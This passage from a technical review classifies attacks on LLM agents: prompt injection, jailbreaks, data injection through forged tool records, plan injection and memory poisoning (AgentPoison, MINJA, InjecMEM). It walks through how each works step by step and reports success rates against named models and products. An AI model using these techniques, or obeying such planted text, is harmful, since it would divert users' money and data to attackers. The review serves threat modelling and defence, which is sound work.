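OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* uses the term in the broader sense. It defines prompt injection as a vulnerability in which a prompt changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This includes jailbreaks, which it describes as a form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. According to the entry, developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's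 training and safety mechanisms.

In early 2024 Willison objected that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The March 2025 edition, NIST (2025), largely meets the objection because it no longer counts a jailbreak as an injection. It classifies a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and keeps indirect prompt injection as a separate class. NIST also separates an attacker's technique from the goal, and classifies attempts to get around restrictions on a system's output under their own goal, misuse enablement. Separating technique from goal is useful in a threat model because two users can type similar tricks, one to obtain a forbidden recipe and the other to extract private data.

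Patlan and colleagues are less consistent. Their review of earlier work describes direct prompt injection as malicious users writing "jailbreaks" to get past a model's safeguards, but their formal definition doesn't mention safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude 4 models came closer to the confused-deputy view. The user is the victim in its description of prompt injection as an attempt by something in the agent's environment, such as a pop-up or hidden text, to make the model depart from the user's original instructions.

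The best argument for using one name for both attacks is that they can exploit the same weakness. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell also tested jailbreaks in which the user forged a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning to claim that policy allowed the answer. Rewriting the forgeries in a different style without changing their meaning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. A model that could reliably tell its own reasoning from a user's text might resist both these jailbreaks and many injections. But an operator defending an agent today cannot retrain the model and has to use other means, such as removing the assistant's power to make payments. That limits what a hostile email can do but does not affect whether a user can get a napalm recipe, so separate names are worth keeping in a threat model. A reviewer who reads a figure for "prompt injection" elsewhere should check whether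 it includes jailbreaks.

### Where the two overlap

Sometimes a user attacks the operator's agent. Willison recounts an example from a 2025 paper on agent design, in which a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to manipulate it into giving a large discount. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but dealers routinely give discounts, and the attack bypasses the dealer's authority over its own prices, so this is direct prompt injection. Asking for a discount is not an attack unless the customer writes the message to pass for something else, such as a new instruction from the dealer.

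Attacks on content rules can be harder to classify, because an operator may put the rules in the system prompt. Willison gives the example of ChatGPT's image generator, which in 2023 relied on written instructions for many of its restrictions. A user who overrides such a rule has broken a content policy through direct prompt injection. If the model also produces something that its developer trained it to refuse, the attack is a jailbreak as well. Recording whether the operator's rule or the model's training failed is useful, because the operator can enforce its own rule in ordinary software but usually depends on the model's developer to improve the training.

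One user can also attack another through shared memory. Patlan and colleagues illustrate this with two users of ElizaOS, Melissa and Bob. Melissa sends the agent a Discord message containing malicious instructions followed by a normal question. The agent answers the question and nothing seems wrong, but it stores the whole message. Bob later asks the agent on X to transfer some ether. Both platforms share one memory, so the agent retrieves Melissa's message and sends Bob's money to the address she planted.

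Melissa's attack is a memory injection, and Bob is the victim. A reviewer who looked only at Melissa's conversation might file it as a failed jailbreak, since a user typed something hostile and got an ordinary answer. Dash and colleagues' threat model excludes both attackers who act as users and memory shared among users, so their results don't measure this risk. If several people share an agent's memory, its threat model should list each of them as a possible writer to everyone else's context.

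An outsider can also put jailbreak wording inside an injection. Willison notes that attack strings that researchers developed in 2023 to break models' safety training can also break defences against prompt injection, especially those that use another model to detect it. A fraudster could add such a string to an email about an invoice. The email is still context manipulation, because the fraudster wants the owner's money and has no right to direct the assistant. The record should list the jailbreak wording as a technique, because it affects which defences will fail.

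### A decision procedure

These steps apply to a past incident or to an attack that a reviewer has imagined.

1. Decide whether anybody set out to misdirect the agent or its model. If nobody did, record a malfunction. The gerbil chatbot stops here.
2. Find out who composed the text that made the difference, whoever typed it. A prompt that the owner copied from a fraudster counts as the fraudster's.
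3. Ask whether the result required authority that the writer lacked and one of the agent's principals held. Misdirecting the owner's invoice, granting the dealer's discount and spending Bob's ether all did. If the answer is yes, the attack is context manipulation.
4. Ask separately whether the model produced something that its developer had trained it to refuse. If it did, and the answer to step 3 was no, the attack is a jailbreak. If the answer to both is yes, keep the label context manipulation and note that the content policy failed too. If the answer to both is no, the attack is neither, or it did not work, in which case repeat steps 3 and 4 for the result the attacker wanted.
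5. For context manipulation, record which of the four named attacks it was and, for a memory injection, the route by which the text got into the store.

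## Tracing attacks that act within the current task

Classifying an attack as indirect prompt injection leaves open how the planted text took effect. Two emails can reach the invoice assistant by the same route and misdirect the same invoice, but the model may take the planted text for an instruction in one and for trusted data in the other. A defence that stops one attack may therefore not stop the other. An attacker who can reach the agent's stored plan can also add a step to it. Each of these attacks can do its damage before the task ends, even if the agent never saves the text to memory.

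### Instruction injection

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a client's March invoice to the address in the client's latest email. A fraudster has also sent the company a message with a line instructing whoever processes it to copy outgoing invoices to an outside address.

1. The model requests the recent messages, and the program adds all of them to the context.
2. The model takes the fraudster's line for an instruction.
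3. It calls the mail tool once to send the client's invoice and once to send the copy.
4. The program carries out both calls, because both are valid uses of a tool the assistant may use.

Recent models resist the cruder versions of this attack well. Choi and colleagues ran 935 instruction injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks, against an agent built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. With no added defence, about two of them (0.2%) succeeded. Weng and colleagues measured a 38.1% success rate on the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The two teams set up their tests differently, but better training probably explains much of the gap.

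AgentDojo is an easy test in one respect because, according to Weng and colleagues, benchmarks of its kind use requests that spell out the action and payloads unrelated to the task. They built their own benchmark, AgentLure, from 40 requests that leave something open, such as paying the latest electricity bill, and wrote eight payloads to suit each one. Without defences, GPT-4o-mini fell for 28.8% of these attacks, a smaller share than on AgentDojo. But simple defences helped less on AgentLure, because an agent that has to read a bill to learn what to pay cannot ignore the bill's contents. The rate was 33.1% when the agent was told to treat outside material as data and ignore any instructions in it, and 34.7% when special tokens marked off that material.

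Instruction injection also still works against products. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a prompt injection that gained unauthorised code execution in Claude Code and Codex while they searched for software vulnerabilities, on models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports injection flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which released mitigations. A near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a product can resist an attacker who studies it specifically.

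### Data injection

A more careful owner might tell the assistant to accept a billing address only from the client. Data injection can defeat that precaution without giving the assistant any instructions.

1. The fraudster emails the company from an ordinary account. Part of the message imitates the format in which the mail tool presents an email, with the client's name as sender and a new billing address.
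2. The mail service records the true sender and stores the whole message as the body of one email.
3. The tool returns that one email, but the model reads two, the second apparently from the client.
4. The model looks for the client's latest email, as the owner asked, and sends the invoice to the address it finds there.

The assistant has followed the owner's request exactly, with the fraudster's value in it.

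Choi and colleagues, who named this attack in July 2026, use two formulas to compare it with instruction injection. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. For the assistant, T includes the sender field and U includes the body. As before, ⊕ means insertion, and ≈ means the model's output is almost the same.

| Instruction injection | Data injection |
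|---|---|
| LLM(I, (T, U ⊕ A)) ≈ LLM(I ⊕ A, (T, U)) | LLM(I, (T, U ⊕ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ⊕ A, U)) |

The two formulas have the same left-hand side because the attacker can write only to untrusted data in both cases. On the right-hand side, A has moved into the owner's instructions in one formula and into the mail service's records in the other.

The second formula does not cover a false claim that the model believes but correctly attributes to a stranger. Choi and colleagues make this distinction when discussing a study of hidden text in CVs, in which the screening model correctly treated the made-up experience as part of the CV. Monday's email about the owner's preferences is a data injection only if the assistant mistakes its claim for a record of what the owner said.

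Besides sender names, an attacker can forge other parts of the context, such as the record of an earlier tool call. If the owner requires a bank-detail check before any change of payee, the fraudster's email could include a fake record of a check that found no problems, which could lead the model to skip the real one.

### Why a model misreads structure that a parser reads correctly

Tools usually return results in a structured format such as JSON, in which delimiters (quotation marks, colons and brackets) show where each field begins and ends. A conventional program reads these delimiters by fixed rules. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the tool puts an escape character in front of it and the program treats it as ordinary text, so nothing the fraudster types can end the body early.

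A language model recognizes the start of a new record by its resemblance to the many examples it has learned from, not by strict rules, so it treats a close enough imitation as the real thing. Escaping changes one character and leaves most of the resemblance intact. SQL injection, by contrast, fails unless the attacker's delimiter is exactly right, because a strict parser reads the input.

Choi and colleagues tested how close the imitation has to be. When they replaced the correct JSON punctuation with various substitutes, some of which have no role in the format, 35.8% to 43.3% of attacks on GPT-5.2 still worked. The overall structure mattered more than the punctuation. Across all the models they tested, complete forged records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fields that did not form a valid record.

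The attacker must know the agent's format. For software that runs on the user's own machine, Choi and colleagues could read the code, watch the output or reverse-engineer the program. When a format existed only on the vendor's servers, they jailbroke the model into revealing it. An attacker can therefore use a jailbreak to prepare an attack on someone else's agent.

### Results on six models

The main experiment gave structured data directly to six 2025 models, without an agent: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Of the 157 test cases, 112 used JSON records of the kind an agent gets from calendars, shared drives, email and GitHub. The other 45 used web pages in the simplified form that browsing agents read. In each task, the model had to pick out a value, such as an email's sender, or process all the data,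 for example by counting events. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

On JSON, attack success rates ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. On web pages, they ranged from 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for both OpenAI models. The web figures are higher partly because browsing agents do not escape page text, so the attacker can use the genuine delimiters. They are also less precise. All are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model faced only about 15 different attacks.

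### Affected products and vendors' responses

Choi and colleagues then attacked three kinds of products. One kind was browsing agents, which turn a web page into a numbered list of its buttons and text. On a test shopping site, the researchers posted a product review that imitated an entry in this list and gave a harmless-looking button the number of the real purchase button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent clicked that number, trying to read more, and bought the product. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labels page elements with random codes that an attacker cannot predict.

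Coding agents were the second kind. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a forged author line made a stranger's GitHub comment look like advice from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the command the comment recommended. In another attack, a proposed code change came with a forged record of its inspection. The agents reviewed the harmless code in that record and merged the malicious code in the actual change. They asked the user's permission first, but the model based its explanation to the user on the same forged data. One request described the attacker's package as the maintainer's suggestion.

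The third kind, general assistants connected to email or chat, is closest to the invoice assistant. ChatGPT and Claude both named the wrong person when a user asked who had sent a message.

The researchers reported the flaws in January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attacks were valid, and Nanobrowser did not reply, according to *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese security firm FPT IS. By July the researchers had heard of no fix, shipped or planned, and nobody had reported a real attack of this type. Vendors did patch the injection flaws shown at Black Hat, perhaps because a faulty permission setting is easier to fix than the way a model processes text.

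Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a note on the research group's site, that the shopping attack still worked on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS adds that the model detected the trick and stopped clicking, but only after it had placed the order.

### Plan injection

Some agents write a plan before they act and consult it after every step. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, extended the four-part definition of context to cover this plan, P, and described an attack that alters it:

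c* = (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ)

To bill a client for March, the invoice assistant might plan to find the hours worked, look up the rate, prepare the invoice and send it. Its program stores these steps in a file. An attacker who can edit the file adds a fifth step, which tells the assistant to send a copy to the bookkeeper but gives the attacker's own address. After sending the invoice, the assistant checks the plan, finds one step left and carries it out. Nothing shows that an outsider added the step, so the model treats it as part of its own earlier reasoning.

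Like direct memory injection, this attack requires write access. Patlan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it through unprotected files on the user's device, external cloud storage or a compromised browser extension. They call this the weakest form of context manipulation because the attacker cannot change the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. But the success rates below apply only to an attacker who already has write access.

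The experiments used two open-source browsing agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agent-E has a planner that directs a separate browsing component. Browser-use has no plan and chooses each step from its memory of the task, so the researchers altered that memory instead of a plan. In 45 web tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, birth date and address to an outside site. For comparison, Patlan and colleagues ran two prompt injections, a weak one that planted text in a single retrieved page and a strong one that planted it in every retrieval.

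Without defences, prompt injection and plan injection succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then wrapped web content in tags, told the agent that anything inside them was data, and added safety rules to the system prompt. These defences sharply reduced the success of both weak and strong prompt injections on Agent-E, but a single plan injection still succeeded in 46% of cases. Altering Browser-use's memory succeeded in up to 63%. The tags probably made little difference against plan injection because they went around text from the web, and the plan came from the agent's own store.

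### Why payloads that fit the task do better

Patlan and colleagues wrote three versions of their payloads: one unrelated to the user's task, one on the same subject, and one, which they call context-chained, that led from the task to the attacker's goal through an intermediate step that seemed useful. In a separate set of privacy attacks on Agent-E, with 15 samples run five times each, these versions succeeded 0%, 35.6% and 53.3% of the time. On Browser-use, the success rates over the 45 web tasks were 19%, 31% and 63%.

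The zero for Agent-E is explained by its planner, which compares each step with the user's request and drops any step that plainly does not belong, such as posting the company's bank details on a website halfway through an invoice. But the planner checks only whether a step is plausible. If the plan starts with looking up the client in a trade register, and the register then requires the company's bank details, each step seems to follow from the last. Browser-use has no planner to make this comparison, and even unrelated payloads sometimes worked on it.

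The type of task also mattered. Payloads on the same subject changed Agent-E's answers on 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones, where the agent could find evidence against the planted answer. An invoice assistant would presumably be harder to mislead about a rate in a signed contract than about which client deserves a discount.

The same approach works from a web page. *Mind the Web* (2025) presents malicious instructions to browsing agents as helpful guidance on the user's task. A payload that fits the task can also get past controls outside the model. In an example from Weng and colleagues, a defence allows an agent only the tools its task requires. The user has asked the agent to pay a bill, so the payment tool is allowed, and the attacker's extra payment uses the same tool.

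### Trust also differs within the data

Most of these defences try to separate instructions from data. Choi and colleagues tested how well this separation protects a whole agent, using GPT-5.2 and 96 AgentDojo tasks. They compared the benchmark's 935 instruction injections with 108 data injections of their own. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases under every defence, but the results for data injection were very different.

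| Defence | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Filter that scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model, without tools, that reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
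| The same, with tracking of where data came from | 23.1% |
| Rules on which tool calls the agent may make | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking, including indirect influence | 0.0% |

The filter caught 326 of the instruction injections but none of the data injections, which contain no commands for it to detect. The model that checked actions against the user's request missed 94 of the 108 data injections because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It flagged the other 14 but gave the right reason for only one.

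The separate model is the most informative case because it keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the invoice assistant, one model would read the emails and return only the client's billing address, and another would send the invoice. The first model misreads the forged record and returns the fraudster's address, which the second uses without ever seeing the email.

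Random codes help because a forged sender field lacks the code that the genuine fields carry. Most of the attacks that still worked added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, a fake payment among the company's receipts would change the total even if the model did not use the payment's field names.

Only strict tracking stopped every attack, but with it, the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. The system's normal version missed some attacks, partly because a bug dropped the source label when a model extracted a value from a tool's response.

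The contrast with instruction injection is probably somewhat exaggerated. The 935 instruction injections had been public for some time, so developers could train against them, while the 108 data injections were new and came from the people proposing the category. Choi and colleagues suggest training models to tell trusted from untrusted data, which may lower the 49.1%. But a defence that only separates instructions from data would remain vulnerable, because it treats an email's sender field and its body alike as data.

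Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats every tool of a browsing agent as a transfer of data between zones of trust. For the invoice assistant, those zones have to be as small as single fields. A reviewer can trace each value that decides an action, such as the address on an invoice, to the field that supplied it and check who can write to that field. Sometimes the field will be the body of an email, as with a client's genuine change of address. Even a perfect label would then show only that the value is untrusted, and the assistant would have to confirm it another way, such as a call to a number already on file.

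## Tracing how planted text enters memory

How planted text gets into an agent's memory depends on what the attacker can access. Some attackers can write directly to the memory store. Others can talk to the agent as its users do. The weakest control only material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

Researchers have attacked memory at all three levels of access, and they measure success at different points. Write success is the share of attacks that leave the planted content in memory. Retrieval success is the share of later tasks in which that content returns to the context. Later-task success is the share of later tasks on which the agent does what the attacker wanted. These rates can differ widely for a single attack, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

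Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that write access and user access are both unrealistic assumptions for a personal assistant, because the attacker would need the user's credentials. That is fair for the invoice assistant, which only its owner can talk to, but not for an assistant that a team shares. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example in *MemPoison* of Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent in the workplace chat service Slack that builds one memory for everybody in a channel. Any member of the channel can talk to it, and so can anyone who takes over a member's account.

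### Writing to the store

An attacker with write access to an agent's memory doesn't have to deceive a model to get an entry stored, but still has to get it retrieved. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a trigger, a short phrase that appears in every planted record and must also appear in the later request.

The agents they attacked retrieve the stored records whose numerical representations are closest to the request's. A search program looks for a trigger x that minimises

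−F(x) + λG(x)

F(x) is the average distance between requests that contain the trigger and the clusters of ordinary requests. G(x) is the average distance between the triggered requests and their own midpoint, and λ sets how much G counts. A low total means that triggered requests land close together in a region far from ordinary ones, where the nearest records are the attacker's. The search also has to keep the trigger readable and keep the model likely to take the attacker's chosen action. Requests without the trigger land elsewhere, and the agents' accuracy on them fell by less than 1% on average.

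Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They planted 20 records among about 23,000 in the driving agent's memory. Across the three agents, a request containing the trigger retrieved only the attacker's records in 81.2% of tests, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure. The 62.6% figure is the right one for comparing AgentPoison with other attacks.

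The trigger is also the attack's main limitation. A former employee who can still write to the invoice assistant's database cannot make the owner type a particular phrase. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in a document the user will ask the agent to summarise. The former employee could more easily write a plain false entry about invoices, which any request about invoices is likely to retrieve. The trigger adds secrecy, because the planted records stay inactive whenever somebody tests the agent without it.

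### Talking to the agent

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes the need for write access. It works on agents that share one memory among all users and store each request with the reasoning used to answer it. For example, if a company's whole staff used the invoice assistant, a dishonest clerk might want requests about client A to return client B's details.

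1. The clerk asks an ordinary question about A and appends a false explanation of why A's details are now under B.
2. The agent repeats this explanation at the start of its reasoning and looks up B. Dong and colleagues call the repeated explanation a bridging step, because it supplies a reason for going from A to B. The agent stores the question and the reasoning together.
3. The clerk asks again, with a little less of the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and goes on producing the bridging step.
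4. Eventually the clerk can leave the explanation out. The store now holds an ordinary question about A, answered with reasoning that leads to B.
5. A colleague asks about A. The agent retrieves the record and follows its example.

The gradual shortening matters because retrieval compares new questions with stored ones, and a stored question that looks ordinary is similar to the questions other users will ask.

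The attack's average success rate was 98.2% for writing planted text into memory and 76.8% on later tasks, across shopping, health-records and question-answering agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The shopping agent stores a record only if the user is satisfied with the result, which doesn't protect it when the user is the attacker.

The memories in these tests were small. The health-records agent started with four records and the other two agents with none. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on later tasks fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, though it stayed above 80% on a second set and in the shopping test. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a memory with thousands of genuine records.

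In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the attack to one message with two parts, an anchor and a command. The anchor is a passage full of words on a chosen topic, such as health, which makes the memory system likely to file the message under that topic and retrieve it for later questions. The command is a short string that a search program tunes to make the model give a fixed answer. Because a memory system may place the retrieved text anywhere in a long prompt, the program tunes the string across many prompts and positions.

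MemoryOS, a memory system from 2025, retrieved the planted command in 46.5% of cases when run with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Once retrieved, the command worked 76.6% of the time, so the whole attack succeeded in 35.6% of cases (0.465 × 0.766). On another system, MemGPT, the whole attack succeeded in 18.1% of cases.

Tuning the command requires full access to the model's weights. A command tuned on the 7-billion-parameter model worked on a fine-tuned copy of it but never on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. A command tuned on two sizes together worked on the 14-billion-parameter version in 64.2% of retrieved cases. The attack therefore mainly threatens agents built on open-weight models or on models derived from them.

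Tian and colleagues also describe a version in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the message, so the attacker never has to talk to the agent. Repairing the tool doesn't end that attack, because the record is already in memory.

### What survives rewriting

InjecMEM works best on systems that store the original text. Wang and colleagues argue that many memory systems select, split and paraphrase what they store, which can destroy a carefully tuned string. Their attack binds the trigger and the false claim into one statement, so the system is less likely to separate them. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they paraphrase. The attack's success rates reached 95%.

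Rewriting is much less of an obstacle to a payload that works through its meaning, because a false statement about where to send invoices is still false when paraphrased. Torres and colleagues sent plain-language payloads to five memory systems, each running on four models, using only emails and calendar invitations. Write success averaged about 98% and fell below 100% only on the two systems that transform content before storing it. The researchers could not see how the agents retrieved entries, so they reworded payloads to resemble the requests they expected, using a public archive of business emails as a guide.

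### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues assume this weakest kind of attacker, who cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or see the agent's reasoning. The attacker knows the agent's public documentation but not which model it runs on. To succeed, the attacker has to make the agent write to memory, control what it writes and have that entry come back in a later session.

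A study of OpenClaw and HERMES, two open-source agents, identified four write channels. Each has a trigger, the event that starts the write, and an authority, which decides what the agent stores.

| Write channel | Trigger | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that directs the agent to save something | The instruction itself |
| Standing retention policy | Any content that arrives during a task | The model's judgement of whether the content fits a policy in the system prompt |
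| Compaction | A system event, such as a full context or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience to procedure | The course of a task, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The agent's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

In the explicit instruction channel, the agent stores what the text specifies without further reasoning. In the other three channels, a model selects what to keep, so the attacker has to influence that selection. The kind of content does not determine the channel. If the owner asks the invoice assistant to save its billing steps as a skill, the channel is explicit instruction, even though the result is a procedure.

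Some agents save everything automatically, which none of the four channels covers. ElizaOS keeps its whole conversation history, and several of the agents that Dong and colleagues attacked store every completed request. The text is stored without passing through an instruction, policy or summary, so an attacker who can get text into the conversation fully controls its stored wording. A threat model should list automatic logging as a fifth channel, with the end of each exchange as its trigger and the writer of the text as its authority.

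### Nine vulnerabilities

Dash and colleagues trace the weakness of their four channels to nine vulnerabilities in the model, the prompts and the surrounding system.

| Level | Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Instruction-data boundary blindness | The model obeys text in a document as if a principal had written it | Explicit instruction |
| Model | Source attribution failure | The model loses track of which source made a claim | Retention policy, compaction |
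| Prompt | Under-specified write policy | The system prompt asks for relevant or important information and sets no firmer limit | Retention policy |
| Prompt | Compaction without source filtering | The compaction prompt doesn't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted text | Compaction |
| System | No write-path validation | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage | All except experience to procedure |
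| System | Shared multi-source context | Outside text can influence decisions about what to save, because it sits beside the user's words | All except experience to procedure |
| System | Manipulable compaction trigger | An outsider can send enough text to start compaction while the payload is still in the context | Compaction |
| System | No validation of new skills | The agent saves a procedure without any inspection | Experience to procedure |
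| System | Self-improvement as amplification | The agent treats steps that ran without error as proven and builds on them | Experience to procedure |

The levels show who can fix a weakness. Only a model's developer can retrain it, but the agent's developer can tighten a vague policy in an afternoon. The compaction trigger is easy to reach because HERMES compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, about the length of a one-page letter.

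The nine are not independent. Dash and colleagues describe the missing check on new skills as structurally the same as the missing check on other writes. Most attacks also need several of the nine at once. For the invoice assistant to save the stranger's false preference, its retention policy has to be loose enough to admit the statement, the model has to lose track of who made it, and the entry has to reach the store unchecked. Fixing any one of these might have kept the entry out.

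### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues also sort attacks into six classes, according to the vulnerabilities they exploit.

| Class | What the attacker plants | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | A command to save something | Explicit instruction |
| Conditional command insertion | A command to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | Explicit instruction |
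| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | The same claim several times, often in different words | Compaction |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact that looks like ordinary useful information | Retention policy |
| False precedent insertion | A record of a past task that never took place, with a harmful step presented as routine | Retention policy |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A harmful step in a task that the agent is likely to save as a procedure | Experience to procedure |

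In conditional command insertion, the user's reply triggers the planted instruction. The owner might ask the invoice assistant to summarise a document, and the assistant might follow the summary with a harmless question. When the owner says yes, the planted condition is met and the assistant saves the false entry. An investigator reading the log would find the owner's agreement just before the memory write.

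Salience-driven compaction poisoning relies on summarisers treating repetition as a sign of importance. In Dash and colleagues' test cases, the planted claim appears at least three times, reworded and spread across sections so that no single instance stands out.

Whether planted text becomes a false precedent or a planted skill depends more on the agent than on the attacker. Dash and colleagues' examples of the two differ only in a web address. One agent stores the text as a record of experience, while another turns it into a procedure. Classifying an incident therefore requires looking at both what the attacker sent and what the agent stored.

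### Payloads with and without visible markers

Some payloads contain wording a filter could look for, such as a command to remember something or a phrase like "from now on". Dash and colleagues call attacks with such wording strong-signal attacks, and include the first three classes in the table among them. The other three classes are weak-signal attacks, whose payloads look like ordinary facts or records. Torres and colleagues similarly separate directive payloads from descriptive ones, which state false facts or make polite requests. Filters built for prompt injection miss more of the payloads that look ordinary.

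The boundary between the two labels is not always clear. Dash and colleagues list statements of what the user prefers or requires as visible markers, but one of their examples of an unmarked false fact is a statement of what the user requires. The stranger's email about the owner's preferences could therefore be classified as either marked or unmarked. It is safer to treat visibility as a matter of degree and assume that a filter will miss the email.

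A payload that tells the agent to save something is an instruction injection in which the commanded action is a memory write. A false fact is harder to classify. On Monday, the invoice assistant may correctly attribute the claim to a stranger, which rules out data injection at that point, but save it without the source. On Thursday, the model treats the claim as trusted data because the saved entry lacks its source. A test that stops at the end of Monday's session would record the attack as failed.

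Some agents also give planted text more authority when it returns from memory. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so planted text from a tool result can reappear in a later session in the part of the context that the model should trust most. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool, which gives a planted entry fewer chances to return.

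### The attacks on ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on ElizaOS agents in 2025, and only the simplest moved real money. They gave an agent an account on X and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to the account asking for a transfer. The agent sent 0.001 ether on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no monetary value. When they repeated the request for Ethereum's main network, the agent sent real funds. ElizaOS hides wallet keys from the model, but this didn't prevent the transfers, because the model's output triggers the tool that uses the keys.

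This attack was prompt injection within a single task, and tagging replies as untrusted data stopped it. But the defence failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS feeds its stored history back to the model, so the model's input included a record of a similar completed transfer, which apparently made the attacker's request look routine. This suggested that a forged record of a transfer in memory would have the same effect.

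Melissa attacked Bob through their shared agent by sending it a Discord message. Between ordinary questions, she inserted invented exchanges in the format ElizaOS uses for its own memory, including the output the agent should pass to the wallet tool. The agent answered only the last question, which was about flowers. When Bob later requested his transfer on X, the history included the forged exchanges, and the agent sent the ether to Melissa's address.

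That transfer took place on Sepolia, so nobody lost money. The choice of network probably made little difference to the agent, which had already obeyed a request for real funds. The demonstration shows that the route works, but not how often.

For the third attack, Patlan and colleagues targeted an agent that handles transfers on Cosmos, a separate blockchain ecosystem, by writing an entry directly to its memory database that redirected all future transfers. When a user then made a genuine request to send tokens to a named recipient, the agent sent them to the attacker instead. The transfer again took place on a test network, and the session contained no new injection. Patlan and colleagues consider direct access to the database harder to get but feasible, because many ElizaOS agents keep their memory in online storage.

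The Cosmos attack, like Melissa's, falls outside Dash and colleagues' threat model, so an operator who adopted that model unchanged would miss both.

### How a planted procedure entrenches itself

An agent may revise a saved procedure each time it uses it, as HERMES does with its skills. Dash and colleagues explain how this can strengthen a harmful step. For example, a planted guide might lead the invoice assistant to download a payment template from an attacker's site while it bills a new client.

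1. The invoice goes out, and the assistant saves the whole task as a skill, including the download.
2. For the next new client, the assistant loads the skill and downloads the template again. The step causes no error, so the assistant treats it as validated.
3. The assistant revises the skill around its existing steps. A later step may now take the bank details from the downloaded template.
4. Removing the download would now break the invoice, and an assistant asked to repair the skill might well restore it.

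The refinement process checks whether the task ran, so a harmful step that lets the task finish will pass every time. If the skill has a broad description, the assistant will also use it for other tasks that match it, and each successful run makes the step look more established.

Dash and colleagues infer this effect from how HERMES works. Their experiments tested whether the agent saved a planted procedure and acted on it in one later session, not how the procedure changed over many revisions. The risk applies only to skills that an agent writes or revises itself. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) study malicious skills that users install ready-made from public marketplaces in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*.

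Yang and colleagues measured something close to entrenchment in stored facts and notes. They planted one payload in a single tool result and followed five memory systems through later sessions, using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. All five wrote the planted content into further entries during those sessions. The researchers had excluded retrieved memories from the record that each session passed to storage, so the content could reach the new entries only through what the agent did or said.

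With simple payloads, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these later entries, depending on the memory system. With payloads that a search program had improved, 37% to 63% did. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make a planted instruction look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but the improved payloads may simply have been more persuasive, which would have produced more copies and also made the agents more likely to obey.

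Copies also make an attack harder to clean up. If the owner deletes the stranger's false preference, the assistant may still have a note from Thursday saying that it sent an invoice to that address, and next week's retrieval can return that note instead. The owner has to find every entry the assistant wrote after reading the false one, which is possible only if the store records what the assistant retrieved before each write.

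## Measuring how often each kind of attack succeeds

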